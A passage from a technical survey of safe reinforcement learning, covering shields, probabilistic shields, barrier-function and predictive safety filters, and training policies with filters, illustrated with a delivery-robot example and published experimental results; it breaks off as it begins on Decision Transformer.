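Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the specification and interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation, whatever the policy did next. A vague abstraction therefore gives the policy less freedom but doesn't make it less safe. If engineers knew only that the inflow was below 3 liters per second, the shield would have to start blocking attempts to open the valve at a lower water level.

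A shield also needs reliable inputs of its own. In one experiment, a policy learned to play the submarine game Seaquest from screen images, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A physical robot that works from camera images has no simulator to read from, so its engineers would need extra sensors or a reliable way to extract the information the shield needs from the images.

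### Shields that allow some risk

The shield described so far blocks any action that has even a tiny chance of leading to a violation. On a slippery floor, where every movement could end in a collision, it may block every action. *Probabilistic shields* are meant for such cases.

An early version, the δ-shield of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. It calculates each action's probability of leading to a safety violation, assuming the safest possible behavior afterwards, and allows the action if δ times that probability is no higher than the safest action's probability. The setting δ controls how strict the shield is, from 0, where it blocks nothing, to 1, where it allows only the safest actions, but does not bound the probability of harm.

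This doesn't meet the warehouse manager's requirement of a collision in at most 5% of deliveries. The slow route has a collision probability of 0, so any positive δ rules out the fast route. With δ = 0, the robot is allowed to always take the fast route and collide in half of its deliveries. The right answer is to take the fast route 10% of the time, but no value of δ produces it.

Risks also add up over an episode. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of its episode and has two earlier opportunities to take an extra 10% risk. If the bound is 20%, the agent can take one of them, which brings the total risk to 19%, but not both, which would bring it to 27.1%. At each opportunity, a δ-shield compares the same two numbers, a 19% risk if the agent takes the extra risk and 10% if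 it doesn't, so if it allows one it allows both. To enforce the bound, a shield has to account for the agent's earlier actions.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with a perfect memory, can both guarantee a bound on the probability of failure and avoid interfering with every safe policy. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always ends in failure, and the bound on failure is 50%. A policy that picks the harmful action in only one room meets the bound, but a policy that picks it in both always fails. If the policy picks the harmful action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. The shield must either block the action, which may interfere with a safe policy, or allow it and risk exceeding the bound.

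One response is to make an assumption about the paths the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield is based on the worst case, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Their optimistic shield is based on the best case and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound is met. A third option is to decide in advance which actions to allow where, for example by allowing the harmful action in the left room and never in the right. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logged choices, adding each choice only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the bound. These shields were safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic one, although they can need very large logs. Newly approved choices can take effect only in the next episode, because updating the shield mid-episode can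 permit unsafe policies.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for assumptions by having the policy declare how it will divide its risk. They add a number $q$ to the state, the largest violation probability still allowed from that point on. At each step, the policy chooses its action probabilities π(a) and also an allowance $q(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

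$$\sum_{a}\pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\ \le\ q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s')\ \ge\ \beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ from state $s$ with action $a$, and $\beta(s')$ is the lowest violation probability that any policy could achieve from $s'$. The first condition keeps the average allowance from rising. The second requires every unsafe state to have an allowance of 1. The probability of reaching an unsafe state therefore can't exceed the starting allowance, whatever the policy has learned so far. In the two-room example, a policy can assign an allowance of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The delivery robot starts with an allowance of 0.05. Taking the fast route with probability $p$ uses $0.5p$, so the robot can take it up to 10% of the time and earn 6.4, the best possible return under that bound.

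The method requires an estimate of β that is not too low. Value iteration, the standard algorithm for such problems, approaches β from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that provides an upper bound.

They trained policies with PPO inside the shield and compared them with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. The tasks were four grid worlds, a data-buffer task and a version of Pacman. The smallest task had 81 states, and Pacman had more than 100,000 even after they left the coins out of the safety model. The allowed violation probability was between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded policies stayed within this limit throughout training, and in the grid worlds their return came close to the maximum of 1 within 100,000 steps. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraint, but their return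 was clearly lower in every task.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues then relaxed the allowed probability to 50%, in case the small values were the problem. In four environments, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian converged within a million steps. In the simpler color-bomb grid and the data-buffer task, CPO reached the optimal policy with roughly the permitted risk, but much more slowly than the shielded policy. PPO-Lagrangian didn't converge in either. These results are averages of only three runs. The comparison also favors the shield, which had the exact probabilities of the safety-relevant transitions from the start, while the other two methods had to learn about danger by encountering it. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 10, which is a heavy penalty when the best return is 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspect that the multiplier adapted too slowly.

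### Filters for continuous actions

A shield can check a short list of actions one by one, but it can't do this for a motor torque or a steering angle, which can take infinitely many values. A safety filter for such actions usually starts from a safe set, which control engineers call a *controlled invariant set*. A robot that moves at 2 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared needs 1 meter to stop. If it is 0.8 meters from a shelf and moving toward it, it has already left the safe set because it can't stop in time.

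For systems with random disturbances, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker definition, in which some policy must keep the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee weakens over longer periods. If ε is 1% and N is 100, the robot can start a new 100-step plan whenever it finishes one inside the set, but the guaranteed probability of staying in the set throughout falls to about 90% after ten plans.

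*Barrier functions* turn a safe set into a test for individual actions. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then accepts an action $a$ only if

$$\dot h(x,a)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a system that obeys the condition never crosses it.

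Suppose the robot's speed responds instantly to commands, and $h$ is its distance from the shelf minus a margin of 0.2 meters. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 meter per second when it is 1.2 meters away, and at up to 0.5 when it is 0.7 meters away. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter picks the closest speed that satisfies the condition. With several motors, the filter searches for the nearest acceptable combination of commands. In many mechanical systems, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the commands, so the search is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

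Finding $h$ is the hard part. A real robot can't change its speed instantly, so if $h$ depends only on distance, it may require harder braking than the motors can deliver. To prevent this, $h$ must also subtract the stopping distance. For a robot arm with many joints or a walking robot, finding a valid $h$ can be harder than training the policy.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid designing such a function by hand. Their *safety layer* learns to predict how an action will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, over a single time step. The prediction is linear in the action:

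$$c_{\text{next}}\ \approx\ c+g^{\top}a .$$

Here $c$ is the current value of the safety signal, and $g$ is a vector of sensitivities, which a small neural network computes from the state. The signal must stay at or below a limit $C$ at every step. If the policy proposes the action μ, the safety layer looks for the closest action that meets the limit. When only one constraint matters at a time, the solution is a short formula:

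$$\lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{c+g^{\top}\mu-C}{g^{\top}g}\Big),\qquad a^{*}=\mu-\lambda g .$$

Suppose the signal is now 0.8, the limit is 1, the sensitivities are (0.3, 0.4) and the policy proposes the action (1, 1).

- The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.5.
- The squared length of the sensitivity vector is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so λ = 0.5/0.25 = 2.
- The corrected action is (1, 1) − 2 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.4, 0.2).
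- The new prediction is 0.8 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 1.0, exactly at the limit.

The correction has a length of 1. Changing only the second part of the action would have required a reduction of 1.25, and changing only the first part about 1.67. The formula gives the shortest correction because it moves the action in the direction that lowers the signal fastest.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They trained the sensitivity network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer, the policies never violated a constraint during training in any of the ten runs per task. When the policy was instead penalized for approaching the walls, it committed many violations, no matter how far from the walls the penalty began. But the random episodes ended whenever the object touched a wall,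 so collecting this data on a physical system could cause some of the accidents the layer is supposed to prevent.

The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can correct too late when the thing it controls has momentum. Dalal and colleagues therefore started the corrections early, at 0.05 from each wall in a corridor of width 1. A heavier or faster vehicle would need a wider margin.

*Predictive filters* look further ahead by simulating, at each step, the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, such as braking until the robot stands still. The filter accepts the action if the simulated robot breaks no constraint and ends in a state where it can remain safely. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Because the filter checked the same fallback plan one step earlier, a safe continuation is always available if the simulation is accurate.

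The robot moving at 2 meters per second could use such a filter with a check every 0.2 seconds. At 1.5 meters from the shelf, another 0.2 seconds at full speed would leave 1.1 meters, which is more than the 1 meter it needs to stop, so the filter accepts the action. At the next check, continuing would leave only 0.7 meters, so the filter rejects the action and the robot brakes, stopping 0.1 meters from the shelf. Engineers don't have to describe the whole safe set in advance, but the robot can use only the states from which its fallback policy can keep it safe, so a better fallback policy gives the main policy more freedom.

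*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns the fallback policy and applies a similar check to probabilities. A task policy maximizes reward, while the fallback policy minimizes the probability of ever breaking the rule. At step $t$, the system executes the task policy's action if the probability of a violation would be below $\epsilon_t$ with the fallback policy in control from the next step on. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts. The values $\epsilon_t$ must sum to at most the total allowed risk.

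Dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps is simple but wasteful. If the total is 5% and an episode has 100 steps, each action can have a risk of only 0.05%. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe tracking the remaining allowance and subtracting only the immediate risk of a violation at each step.

RECREG checks each action the task policy draws, regardless of how likely the policy was to draw it. With a risk bound of 5%, it would always block the delivery robot's fast route, which has a 50% risk, and the robot would earn 6. The 2025 probabilistic shield would let the robot earn 6.4. However, in experiments where both methods had the exact transition probabilities, RECREG earned more in all four environments.

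| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | 2025 shield: return | 2025 shield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Color bomb, second version | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

Goodall and Belardinelli blame the older shield's enlarged set of choices. A policy that must assign an allowance to every possible next state has much more to learn than one that only picks an action. The shield permits the best policy, but training may not find it. One measured safety level for each method is slightly below the requirement, by no more than the reported margin of error.

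### What the guarantee rests on

The proofs behind these designs depend on an accurate model. If the tank's real inflow could reach 3 liters per second, the shield would still allow the valve to be opened at 93 liters, which could bring the level to 102. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the agent automatically wins the game and the shield treats every action as safe from then on. A builder should therefore treat such an event as an alarm and hand control to an emergency procedure.

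The safety layer depends on its sensitivities in the same way. If the true values in the worked example were (0.45, 0.6), 1.5 times the estimates, the corrected action (0.4, 0.2) would bring the signal to 1.1 instead of 1. With the limit set to 0.9, the corrected action would have been (0.28, 0.04) and the true signal 0.95. A margin can compensate for a model error of known size, but it also restricts the policy when the model is right.

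The system must also start in a state from which it can stay safe. For example, no filter can prevent a collision if the robot starts 0.8 meters from a shelf, moving toward it at 2 meters per second. For the probabilistic shields, the lowest achievable risk from the starting state must be within the bound.

The specification also has to cover the real hazard. The rules for the water tank cover only its level and its valve, so a policy that saves energy by letting the water go cold would pass every check. Similarly, a proof that the robot never touches a shelf does not show that it will avoid people walking between the shelves.

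Engineers often have to learn the model from data. In their 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimated transition probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield uses the same allowances as the 2025 version, but the conditions must hold even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities within these intervals.

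In the eight recorded fast trips from the discussion of offline data, the robot collided twice, so the estimated collision probability is 25%. A shield that used this estimate would let the robot drive fast in 20% of deliveries to meet a 5% bound on collisions. Since the true probability is 50%, the robot would collide in 10% of deliveries, twice the permitted rate. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate runs from about 3% to 65%. A robust shield would use the upper end, 65%, and allow fast trips in only 7.7% of deliveries. The robot would then earn 6.31 and collide in 3.8% of deliveries. With 400 collisions in 800 trips, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 54%, and the robot could earn 6.37, close to the 6.4 it could earn if the probability were known.

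This calculation assumes that the slow route is safe. A hundred slow trips without a collision would still be consistent with a collision probability of up to 3.6% at the same confidence level, so those trips alone couldn't establish a bound of 1%. To rule out a transition that never occurred in the data, the robust method needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

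Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on two versions each of the data-buffer, color-bomb and Pacman tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair. When samples were few or moderate, shields based on single estimates had good returns but often failed the safety requirement. The robust shields met it, and their returns started low but approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as the data accumulated. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. The safety measurements are coarse, with 15 evaluation episodes and three runs per setting. The method also requires samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

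RECREG can also work without a known model, but with weaker guarantees. One version estimates the transition probabilities from experience, and its guarantee applies only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. Halving the tolerated error takes four times as many visits. Another version learns the violation probabilities without a model, and its guarantee holds only once learning has converged. Both versions assume that any excessive risk shows up within a fixed number of steps. For image inputs, Goodall and Belardinelli run the check inside a learned world model, so safety depends on that model's accuracy.

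The same problem affects learned safe sets for continuous states. Hashimoto and colleagues estimate theirs from recorded transitions and shrink it where the data leave doubt. Their theorem covers a set chosen before looking at the data and requires independent data for each step of the calculation. A shield that keeps enlarging its safe set with newly collected data meets neither condition, so they present that version as a practical template without its own guarantee.

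Accurate predictions don't necessarily make a good filter. When Dalal and colleagues trained their sensitivity network on episodes that each repeated one random action, it predicted the safety signal more accurately than with their original training data, but the resulting safety layer worked less well. A filter has to evaluate actions that the policy hasn't tried yet, so its training data need to cover a wide variety of actions, not just those whose effects are easiest to predict.

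## Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

Engineers can attach a shield or a safety filter to a finished policy, or run it throughout training so that the policy learns from the corrected actions. Attaching it afterwards is simpler, but many of the complaints that filters reduce performance arise from this approach, because the policy then acts under conditions it did not encounter in training.

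### Adding a filter to a finished policy

A policy might keep proposing full speed ahead after the robot has braked to a stop 0.1 meters from the shelf. If the robot accelerates as hard as it brakes, the filter allows the first 0.2 seconds of acceleration, because the robot would then be 0.06 meters from the shelf and need only 0.04 meters to stop. At the next check, the filter makes the robot brake. The robot stops 0.02 meters from the shelf, where the filter rejects every further attempt to move forward. Engineers call this stop-and-start motion *chattering*. A robot driving along a wall could chatter for the whole trip if its policy kept steering into the wall.

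Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024) measured the effect on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure eight, so accurate flying conflicted with safety at the edges. They trained PPO policies with and without a predictive filter. When training with the filter, they also penalized each correction in proportion to its squared size and started every episode in a state that the filter had certified as safe. The highest possible return was 250. The last column shows chattering, measured by how quickly the motor commands changed.

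| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Command changes with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

Adding the filter to the first policy reduced its return by a tenth. Training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss, giving a return of 214. An ordinary penalty for violations recovered a little less than half, giving 210, but this difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14. On a real drone, the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 264 out of 375 with the filter added. Training with a violation penalty raised this to 312, and training with the filter raised it to 316. The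 filter made a much bigger difference to safety during training. In simulation, the drone violated a constraint in 0.2% of training steps with the filter and in 67% with the penalty of 0.1.

A correction can also push a robot into situations that its training data don't cover, which is a particular problem for vision-language-action models that learn by imitating demonstrations. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every trial.

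They fine-tuned each model on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more, which came in three versions. In one, the arm took the direct path, and the obstacles were out of its way. In another, it took curved or offset paths with no obstacles present. In the third, it went over or around obstacles that blocked its path. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

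| Extra demonstrations | Filter | π0.5: sponge | π0.5: drawer | GR00T: sponge | GR00T: drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacles | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 rarely finished the task with it on. Without the filter, it had completed 30% of the sponge trials and 45% of the drawer trials, all with collisions. Varied demonstrations mostly fixed this with the same amount of data, even when they contained no obstacles. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 completed 50% of the sponge trials after training on varied paths and 60% after training on paths around obstacles, compared with 5% for direct paths.

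Huang and colleagues also prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to the situations the robot encounters when the filter is running, provided the new demonstrations resemble those situations more than the ordinary ones do. Engineers can't check this condition in advance, because the situations depend on the filter, the scene and the policy. The evidence for using varied data therefore comes from the experiments. Varied data also can't replace the filter. Without the filter, π0.5 collided in 20% to 35% of sponge trials with familiar obstacle set-ups and in 50% to 65% with unfamiliar ones.

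Another option is to fit the filter to the policy. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) freezes a robot hand's policies and trains a filter for them in about four hours. The filter learns to keep the system safe while changing the policies' actions as little as possible. Because it trains on the task with the policy running, its training data includes the policy's responses to corrections.

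### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

Training with the filter requires choosing which action to credit with the result. In the earlier example, the policy proposed the action (1, 1) and the safety layer executed (0.4, 0.2). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests crediting the proposed action in on-policy algorithms such as PPO. These algorithms learn from actions drawn from the current policy, which may almost never choose the executed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that came from elsewhere, so they can credit the executed action, which produced the result.

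With both choices, the safety layer can turn different proposed actions into the same executed action. For example, it turns (0.7, 0.6), (1, 1) and (1.3, 1.4) into (0.4, 0.2). Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A learner that treats the filter as part of the environment credits the return to the proposed action. All three proposals earn the same return, so the reward does not favor the one nearest to the safe actions.

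The learner can instead treat the filter as part of the policy, crediting the executed action and differentiating through the correction. But moving the proposal in the direction (0.3, 0.4) doesn't change the executed action, so the derivative in that direction is zero and the learner again gets no signal to move the proposal back.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether training treats the filter as part of the environment or differentiates through it. For advantage actor-critic (A2C), which draws its actions at random and estimates only the value of states, even the training updates are identical. The choice matters for twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which outputs a single action and estimates the value of state-action pairs. In three of their four tasks, TD3 did clearly better when it treated the filter as part of the environment,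 and several runs that differentiated through the filter failed to converge. They attribute this to the fact that an imperfect value estimate is never completely flat, so it can still move the policy in a useful direction, whereas the filter's derivative can be exactly zero, which gives the policy nothing to learn from.

Penalizing the squared size of the correction distinguishes the three proposed actions, which would receive penalties of 0.25, 1 and 2.25 at a weight of 1. With such penalties, TD3 also converged when it differentiated through the filter. The better of two variants always matched or beat the penalized version that treated the filter as part of the environment, but it needed more computation.

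In principle, the penalty doesn't reduce the best achievable return, because the policy can avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself. But a policy that explores by adding random noise to its actions will sometimes be penalized near an obstacle even if its average action is safe, so training favours keeping a greater distance. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced A2C's return. The drone's return also fell from 214 to 202 when the penalty weight rose from 1 to 100.

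Without a penalty, a policy can come to depend on its filter. Suppose the delivery robot trains behind a shield that replaces the fast route with the slow one. Proposing either route earns 6, so training doesn't favor the slow one. If the robot learns to propose the fast route, it is safe with the shield but would collide in half of its deliveries without it.

The drone policy trained with a correction weight of 1 was similarly dependent on the filter, and its return dropped to 31 without it. Higher weights preserved the return, but the drone still violated constraints. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports a collision in 98.3% of episodes after removing the filter from policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm. Adding a loss that trained the policies to imitate a filtered controller eliminated collisions in the training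 setting of three agents and four obstacles. With 16 agents, 2% to 13% of episodes still had collisions.

### When training with a filter costs nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, reply to the complaint with a theorem. They compare filtered training with the best policy that never enters a failure state, where "never" means with probability zero. Their theorem uses a *perfect filter*, which is based on the largest possible safe set and has two properties:

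- Every action it executes is safe, meaning that the next state is certain to be in the safe set.
- It leaves every safe proposal unchanged.

The *filtered decision process* is the original environment with this filter built in. When the policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment returns the reward and next state for the executed action $\phi(s,a)$. The learner is still solving an ordinary Markov decision process, and it attributes each outcome to the action it proposed.

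The central step of the proof is short. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for executing $a$ in state $s$ plus the best discounted return available afterwards. Then

$$\max_{\text{all }a} Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)\;=\;\max_{\text{safe }a} Q(s,a).$$

The left side can't be larger, because the filter only executes safe actions, and it can't be smaller, because the policy can propose any safe action and have it executed. The two problems therefore have the same optimal return. A policy that comes within ε of the optimum behind the filter also comes within ε of the best never-violating policy, as long as the same filter keeps running after training.

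The filter's substitute actions don't have to be good. Suppose the filter stops the delivery robot at the entrance to the fast route. A policy trained without the filter would leave the robot standing there, earning nothing, while one trained with it would learn that the fast route earns nothing and take the slow one, earning 6. The theorem therefore supports training with a filter but gives no assurance that adding one later will work.

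It also needs several assumptions:

- Every episode starts in the safe set.
- Rewards are bounded, and the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. This excludes a filter that is still learning.
- A perfect filter is available. If the filter is safe but too strict, the same argument only shows that training can find the best policy the filter permits. If a third route earned 8 and never caused a collision, but the filter couldn't verify this, the robot would still earn 6.
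- The learning algorithm converges. Oh and colleagues show that convergence carries over from ordinary decision problems to filtered ones, provided the algorithm's conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold. Large neural networks often have no such guarantee to carry over, and the theorem doesn't say how long learning takes.

"No loss" means no loss compared with the best never-violating policy, which earns 6 in the delivery example. A budget of 0.5 allows a return of 7, and a 5% limit on collision probability allows 6.4. The difference can be much larger when accidents are rare. If the fast route had a collision probability of one in a million, either limit would let the robot always take it and earn 10. The perfect filter would still block it, because the probability isn't zero. The theorem is an answer to the complaint for someone who needs a prohibition, but someone who can accept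 a budget may still give up a lot of return by using such a filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained the task policies using SAC with one of two filters active, both of which used a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter used a network to estimate whether the situation was safe. The rollout-based filter, a predictive filter, accepted an action only if the fallback policy could then bring the simulated car almost to a stop within 100 steps. A stationary car is safe in these tasks because nothing else moves.

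Every method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some because its network made errors, but fewer than either of the comparison methods without a filter, CPO and ordinary SAC, for which a violation ended the episode. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle.

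On Goal, both filtered versions earned about as much as ordinary SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the version with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a higher final return than any other method. CPO earned almost nothing in the first 150,000 steps but eventually matched ordinary SAC. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped more on Circle because driving faster there often leads into the wall, and the filter removed many of these useless attempts.

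These results fit the theorem, but the experimental setup favors the filters. Their fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policies, and the violation counts exclude that stage. The rollout-based filter also needed a simulator at every step. CPO can't reuse old data as SAC does, and its network had layers of 64 units instead of 256, so its slow start is weak evidence about constrained training in general.

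Other robotics groups have adopted the same approach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies it to competitive robot games, using the same filter in training and deployment so that the policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy through a learned filter with no safety term in the reward. Its safety result assumes an ideal filter, so, as the paper acknowledges, it gives no guarantee for the deployed controller, which uses an approximate one.

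### Smoother corrections

Even if the best return is available behind a filter, abrupt corrections can make it hard to learn. One remedy is a filter whose corrections training can differentiate through, combined with a loss that overcomes the zero derivative. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, built one for a simulated four-legged robot. Five networks predict whether the robot will avoid a failure over the next $H$ steps, and the filter uses a pessimistic average of their predictions. If a proposal $u$ doesn't meet the safety condition $a^{\top}u\ge c$, the filter executes

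$$u^{*}=u+\frac{c-a^{\top}u}{a^{\top}a+\sigma^{2}/\lambda_s}\,a .$$

The vector $a$ describes how the predicted safety changes with the action. The formula is the same as the safety layer's except for the term $\sigma^{2}/\lambda_s$, where $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the networks and $\lambda_s$ is a fixed setting. This term weakens the correction when the networks disagree, which seems odd for a safety mechanism. With $\lambda_s$ set to 1,000, though, it has little effect unless the action barely influences the predicted safety. PPO trains with the filter running, and an *anticipation loss* pulls the policy's average proposal toward the corrected action.

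Ju and colleagues tested the robot on flat and uneven ground with random errors in its actions or sudden pushes. It completed more episodes than a robot trained with PPO alone or one with a filter based on a learned barrier function. The best prediction horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the predictions became too pessimistic under unfamiliar conditions, and the extra corrections lowered the return. Because the method changes both the safety prediction and the training, the main comparison doesn't show how much the anticipation loss contributed.

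Cao, Zhao and colleagues replaced the abrupt correction with a gradual one. Their system, AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe, blends the policy's action with that of a fallback controller:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-w)\,a_{\text{policy}}+w\,a_{\text{safe}},\qquad w=\frac{e^{\,p(1-m)}-1}{e^{\,p}-1}.$$

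Here $m$ is the safety margin, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its boundary, and $p$ determines how late the fallback controller takes over. Halfway to the boundary, the fallback controller has a weight of 27% if $p=2$ and less than 1% if $p=10$. At the boundary, it has full control for any $p$. A network learns $p$ along with the policy.

As long as $w$ is below 1, different proposals lead to different executed actions, so there is no aliasing. The blend also reduces the policy's random exploration near the boundary. But it changes safe proposals too, so it isn't a perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' sense. The policy can partly compensate by proposing larger actions. With $w=0.5$ and a fallback action of 0, a proposal of 0.8 gives an executed action of 0.4, but if the largest possible action is 1, the executed action can't exceed 0.5.

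To test the effect of abrupt switching, Cao and colleagues trained a cart to balance a pole at a target position while the fallback controller steered it toward position 0. When the target was 0.1 or 0.2 meters away and the filter switched abruptly to the fallback controller, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and errors in the learned value estimates rose sharply at the same time. With blending, the fallback controller's weight continued to fall.

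On four simulated tasks, they also compared AutoSafe with filters, constrained training, and methods that learn on top of a safe controller. Each cell gives the average return and the number of safety violations over five runs.

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety method | 479; 74 | −155; 24 | 0.6; 2,437 | 602; 1,896 |
| Filter: switch to fallback (SimplexRL) | 385; 0 | −124; 0 | 18; 50 | 1,881; 0.2 |
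| Filter: barrier function | 448; 44 | −143; 13 | 132; 877 | 13; 17,502 |
| Safe controller, learned weighting | 474; 40 | −384; 0 | 89; 47,150 | 477; 961 |
| Safe controller plus learned correction | 478; 16 | −503; 48 | 0.4; 1,259 | 1,494; 523 |
| Penalty based on a Lyapunov function | 475; 19 | −196; 20 | 0.1; 8,391 | 409; 2,082 |
| Lagrangian method | 475; 99 | −193; 24 | 0.0; 262,756 | 18; 17,825 |
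| AutoSafe | 478; 0 | −131; 0 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |

AutoSafe was the only method with no violations in any of the four tasks. Its advantage in return over SimplexRL was less consistent. SimplexRL did slightly better on glucose, and the difference on the four-legged robot was well within the variation between runs. AutoSafe's clearest gain in return was on the quadrotor. SimplexRL also had 50 violations in that task with the same kind of fallback controller, apparently because switching at the last moment was too late.

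The barrier-function filter violated the constraints in every task, so its low returns aren't evidence against Oh and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the filter enforces the constraints. AutoSafe needs a fallback controller designed from a model of the system, and Cao and colleagues note that an inaccurate or overly cautious model can still limit what the policy learns.

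## Giving a sequence model a safety budget as input

Training with a Lagrange multiplier usually produces a policy for a single budget, so changing the budget requires retraining. Sauté RL avoids the retraining, but its policy still learns by trial and error, which includes collisions. A sequence-model policy can also take the budget as an input, and it can learn from recorded episodes alone, with the same kind of supervised training as a language model.

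### Choosing a return at run time

The first version dealt only with reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, wrote each recorded episode as a sequence of tokens, the units that a transformer reads, with three tokens per step:

$$(R_1,s_1,a_1,\;R_2,s_2,a_2,\;\dots,\;R_T,s_T,a_T),\qquad R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and $R_t$ is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The episode is already over, so $R_t$ can be computed by adding up the recorded rewards. For example, if the delivery robot made three deliveries in a morning, one by the fast route and then two by the slow route, and earned rewards of 10, 6 and 6, the returns-to-go are 22, 12 and 6.

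During training, the network reads a stretch of K steps and predicts the recorded action at each one, with all later tokens hidden. Training minimizes squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones. Because the recording supplies every target action, the method needs no critic, so there is no estimated value for the policy to exploit.

A running robot has no recorded future to add up, so the operator supplies a wish instead:

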